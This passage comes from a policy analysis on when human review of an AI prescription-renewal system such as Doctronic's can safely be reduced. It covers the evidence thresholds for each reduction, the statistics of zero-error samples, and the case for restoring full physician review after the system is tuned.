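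If no remote reviewer is available, the access argument justifies using a system that does better than the care people now get, but not monitoring it less closely. The programme should collect outcomes from these patients at least as carefully as from others, and compare them with the outcomes of similar people who had no access to the AI.

### Evidence for each reduction

Very few people say they would accept AI diagnosing alone, so a hospital that reduces review should be able to show the public why doing so is safe.

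| Reduction | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| From reviewing every case beforehand to reviewing every case soon afterwards | Reviewers who judged independently found almost no serious errors, and staff can reverse an error before it does harm |
| From reviewing every case to reviewing a sample | Later reviews almost never changed a patient's treatment, and the sample is large enough to show if errors become more common |
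| From a clinician reading every file to reading only those the AI doesn't clear | A silent trial, with follow-up of the people the AI would have cleared, found that it missed no more illness than clinicians do |

"Almost no serious errors" has to be defined as a number. If reviewers find no serious errors in a given number of cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by that number. If they found none among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the rate could be as high as one in 83, and if they found none among the first 1,250, it could still be one in about 420. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 patients without any. It would also need data on outcomes, such as hospital admissions in the weeks after a renewal, because reviewers can miss errors.

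Even 3,000 patients would give an average of only about 16 for each drug on a list of 190. The state could reduce review for allergy tablets first, because a missed problem with one is rarely fatal, while a missed problem with a blood thinner can be.

Each reduction in review should apply only to the version, drugs and patients that the company tested. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because reviewers found it too cautious. That may well be sensible, but it would make the AI more likely to approve renewals it should refuse. After tuning, physicians should therefore go back to reviewing every renewal before it goes out. They should also do this for any drug the company adds to the list.
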